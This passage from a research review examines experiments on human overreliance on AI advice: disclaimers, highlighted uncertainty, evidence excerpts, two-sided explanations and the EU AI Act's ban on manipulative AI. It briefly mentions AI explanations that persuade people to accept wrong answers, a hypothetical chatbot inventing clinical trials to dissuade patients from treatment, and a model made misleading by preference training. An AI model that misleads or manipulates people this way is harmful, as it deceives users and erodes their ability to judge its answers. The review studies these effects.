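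The extra steps made people better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, raising discrimination from about 8 points to 19. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the AI was usually right, so a small loss on many right suggestions cancelled a large gain on a few wrong ones. By these figures, if the AI is right with probability p, the extra steps change accuracy by 19(1 − p) − 5p percentage points. Accuracy therefore improves only when the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, it would fall by between 2 and 3 points.

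The three kinds of extra step did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. Waiting lengthened each decision by up to half a minute, and deciding first means doing the task once without help. People also found the versions with extra steps more complex.

Buçinca and colleagues report that the steps mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort. This held for the full task of choosing both the ingredient to remove and its replacement, but when the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts. The share of correct answers rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy mental effort and from 9% to 26% among the others.

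People who answer a question before getting an AI's advice can still be swayed by bad advice. Jones and colleagues' students had all answered before they talked to an AI adviser, but without feedback many still switched to a bad adviser's answer. An interruption gives people a reason to check an answer but doesn't reduce the effort of checking, which Vasconcelos and colleagues found to be important.

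### Disclaimers, highlighting and unstated answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested what three other remedies add when people decide before seeing the AI's advice. All 400 participants decided first, so the experiment can't show whether Buçinca and colleagues' result replicates. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it deliberately wrong, and answered again. Correct answers earned a bonus.

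One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it. A third saw words in red or pink where the model had been unsure which word to use. The fourth saw an argument that did not state the answer, so they had to work out which answer it supported. The table covers logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| | Ordinary advice | Disclaimer | Uncertain words highlighted | Answer left unstated |
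|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Wrong advice followed | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Discrimination | 10 points | 27 points | 14 points | 21 points |
| Time spent on the advice | n/a | Little change | Longer | Longest |

Highlighting did little to help people tell right advice from wrong. It lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14, so people mostly became more reluctant to follow any advice. The disclaimer performed best and was the only remedy that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed (p = 0.04).

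That result could easily be chance, since it was the one significant result among 12 comparisons Bo and colleagues made of this ratio across the two tasks. Each version's figures also rest on only about 175 decisions, and people's final accuracy did not differ significantly between versions. A disclaimer that appears under every answer doesn't show which answers to doubt, so it can help only by making readers check more carefully. Participants saw the disclaimer at most four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that regular users may learn to ignore it. Liao and Sundar's warning icon likewise did little unless people also clicked a verification button.

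The jar task shows how a remedy can reduce overreliance without helping people tell good advice from bad. When the advice left out the final number, the share of people who moved more than halfway towards bad advice fell from 61% to 45%. The share who moved that far towards good advice fell from 80% to 45%, so by this measure people no longer distinguished between the two. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt. If any movement towards the advice counts, however, the gap between good and bad advice widened slightly, from 6 to 10 points.

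On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice. Asking people how sure they feel is therefore a poor way to tell whether a remedy has worked.

### Putting the evidence beside the answer

A system can make answers quicker to check instead of just telling people to check them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, real sources improved people's decisions, but most participants never opened one, so it may help to show the relevant passage next to the answer.

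In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had participants check details, such as a study's location and findings, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation of why the answer was appropriate.

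People judged answers about as accurately with the excerpts as with the full article, and did so faster. The AI's explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more answers and were less likely to notice errors. The full article may still have been safer for complicated answers, such as a study's main finding, because a few paragraphs can leave out an important qualification.

The excerpts came from a simple search program that matched words and made no argument, which may be why they saved time without persuading people. But checking was the participants' whole job, so the experiment doesn't show how many ordinary users would read an excerpt. Participants also judged whether an answer matched its source, which is easier than judging whether the source is right.

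Highlighting the supporting facts makes checking even faster, but it can also persuade people that the answer is correct. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to questions about mathematics and short texts. In some answers, highlighting linked each step of the reasoning to the facts it used. The highlighting cut the average time from 62 seconds to 47, but it also tended to make people believe the answer was correct. Readers may see that a fact is in the question and overlook a mistake in how the AI used it.

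### Arguments for and against

Most explanations support the answer they come with, but Palod and colleagues gave one group an explanation that argued both for and against the answer. That group accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones, compared with 61% and 53% with no explanation. The gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers therefore grew from 8 to 21 points.

People who saw the model's raw reasoning were as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who saw this kind of explanation. Discrimination was 21 points in both groups, and both judged 60.4% of answers correctly. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' claim that only this kind of explanation improved discrimination. The groups differed in how readily they accepted answers, which matters if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

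The 13-point rise in discrimination could also be chance, because with 25 people in each group its standard error is about 10 points. The two-sided explanations seemed to help most when people thought they could solve the problem given more time (64% accuracy, versus 47% with the answer alone). People who said they already knew the answer did worse with them (62% versus 80%), but there were few such cases. Participants also called the two-sided explanations helpful less often than the one-sided ones (72% versus 83%). A company that chose designs by user ratings would therefore pick the one-sided version, which gave people less help in spotting wrong answers.

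### Three untested proposals

Fan and colleagues found that framed explanations keep trust in wrong answers high, and they make three proposals based on this finding. They say they did not build or test any of the proposals.

The first is to restrict how an AI frames its answers. It would explain them in a fixed step-by-step template with an explicit statement of uncertainty, and would have less freedom to rephrase. This could remove flattery and decoration, but a dispassionate, orderly template resembles the expert style that Fan and colleagues consider most persuasive. Costello and colleagues' instruction to use only accurate arguments suggests that restricting content may help more than restricting style.

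Fan and colleagues' second proposal is to check citations and numbers automatically. The system would look up each one, mark it as verified or unverifiable, and play down or block explanations with unverifiable claims. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), the best model backed up about 75% of medical claims with exact quotations that fully supported them. A strict system would therefore block many explanations that are correct but poorly sourced.

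Verified claims can also support a wrong answer. A checker would confirm that Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun, and marking that claim as verified might make a wrong answer about Mercury's temperature more convincing. Li and Aral's study of coloured highlighting is the closest existing test, but it didn't measure whether people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The third proposal is to apply stricter rules where people are most easily misled. The system would express more uncertainty on hard questions, add warnings in risky subjects, and give opposing arguments when it detected that someone trusted it too much. Like a disclaimer, a warning on every medical answer wouldn't help people tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Confidence labels wouldn't either, unless the stated confidence closely tracked accuracy. The system would also need to detect excessive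 trust, and the behaviour patterns Liu and colleagues describe aren't reliable enough for that yet.

Fan and colleagues suggest first comparing template explanations with unrestricted ones in their own survey, but that would measure trust ratings, which often fail to predict decisions. A better experiment would give right and wrong answers the same framing, include a group that sees no explanation, and pay people for correct decisions. It would also let participants look things up, and would record how long they took. A test of verification marks should include true claims that the checker can't confirm and wrong answers in which every claim is true. It should also last long enough to show whether people stop noticing the marks.

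To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement in discrimination, each group in such a test would need to judge about 800 right answers and 800 wrong ones, and more if each person judges several. Palod and colleagues' groups judged about 100 of each.

### What EU law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban has applied since February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break it have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To be banned, a technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A warm tone, a tidy table or an unnecessary footnote would rarely meet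 these conditions, and under the Act's preamble, common, lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not manipulative in themselves. A chatbot that invented clinical trials to talk patients out of cancer treatment might well meet the conditions. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that became misleading through ordinary preference training, like Wen and colleagues'. A technique can be banned for distorting behaviour even if that was not its aim, but a habit that nobody intended may not count as a manipulative or deceptive technique.
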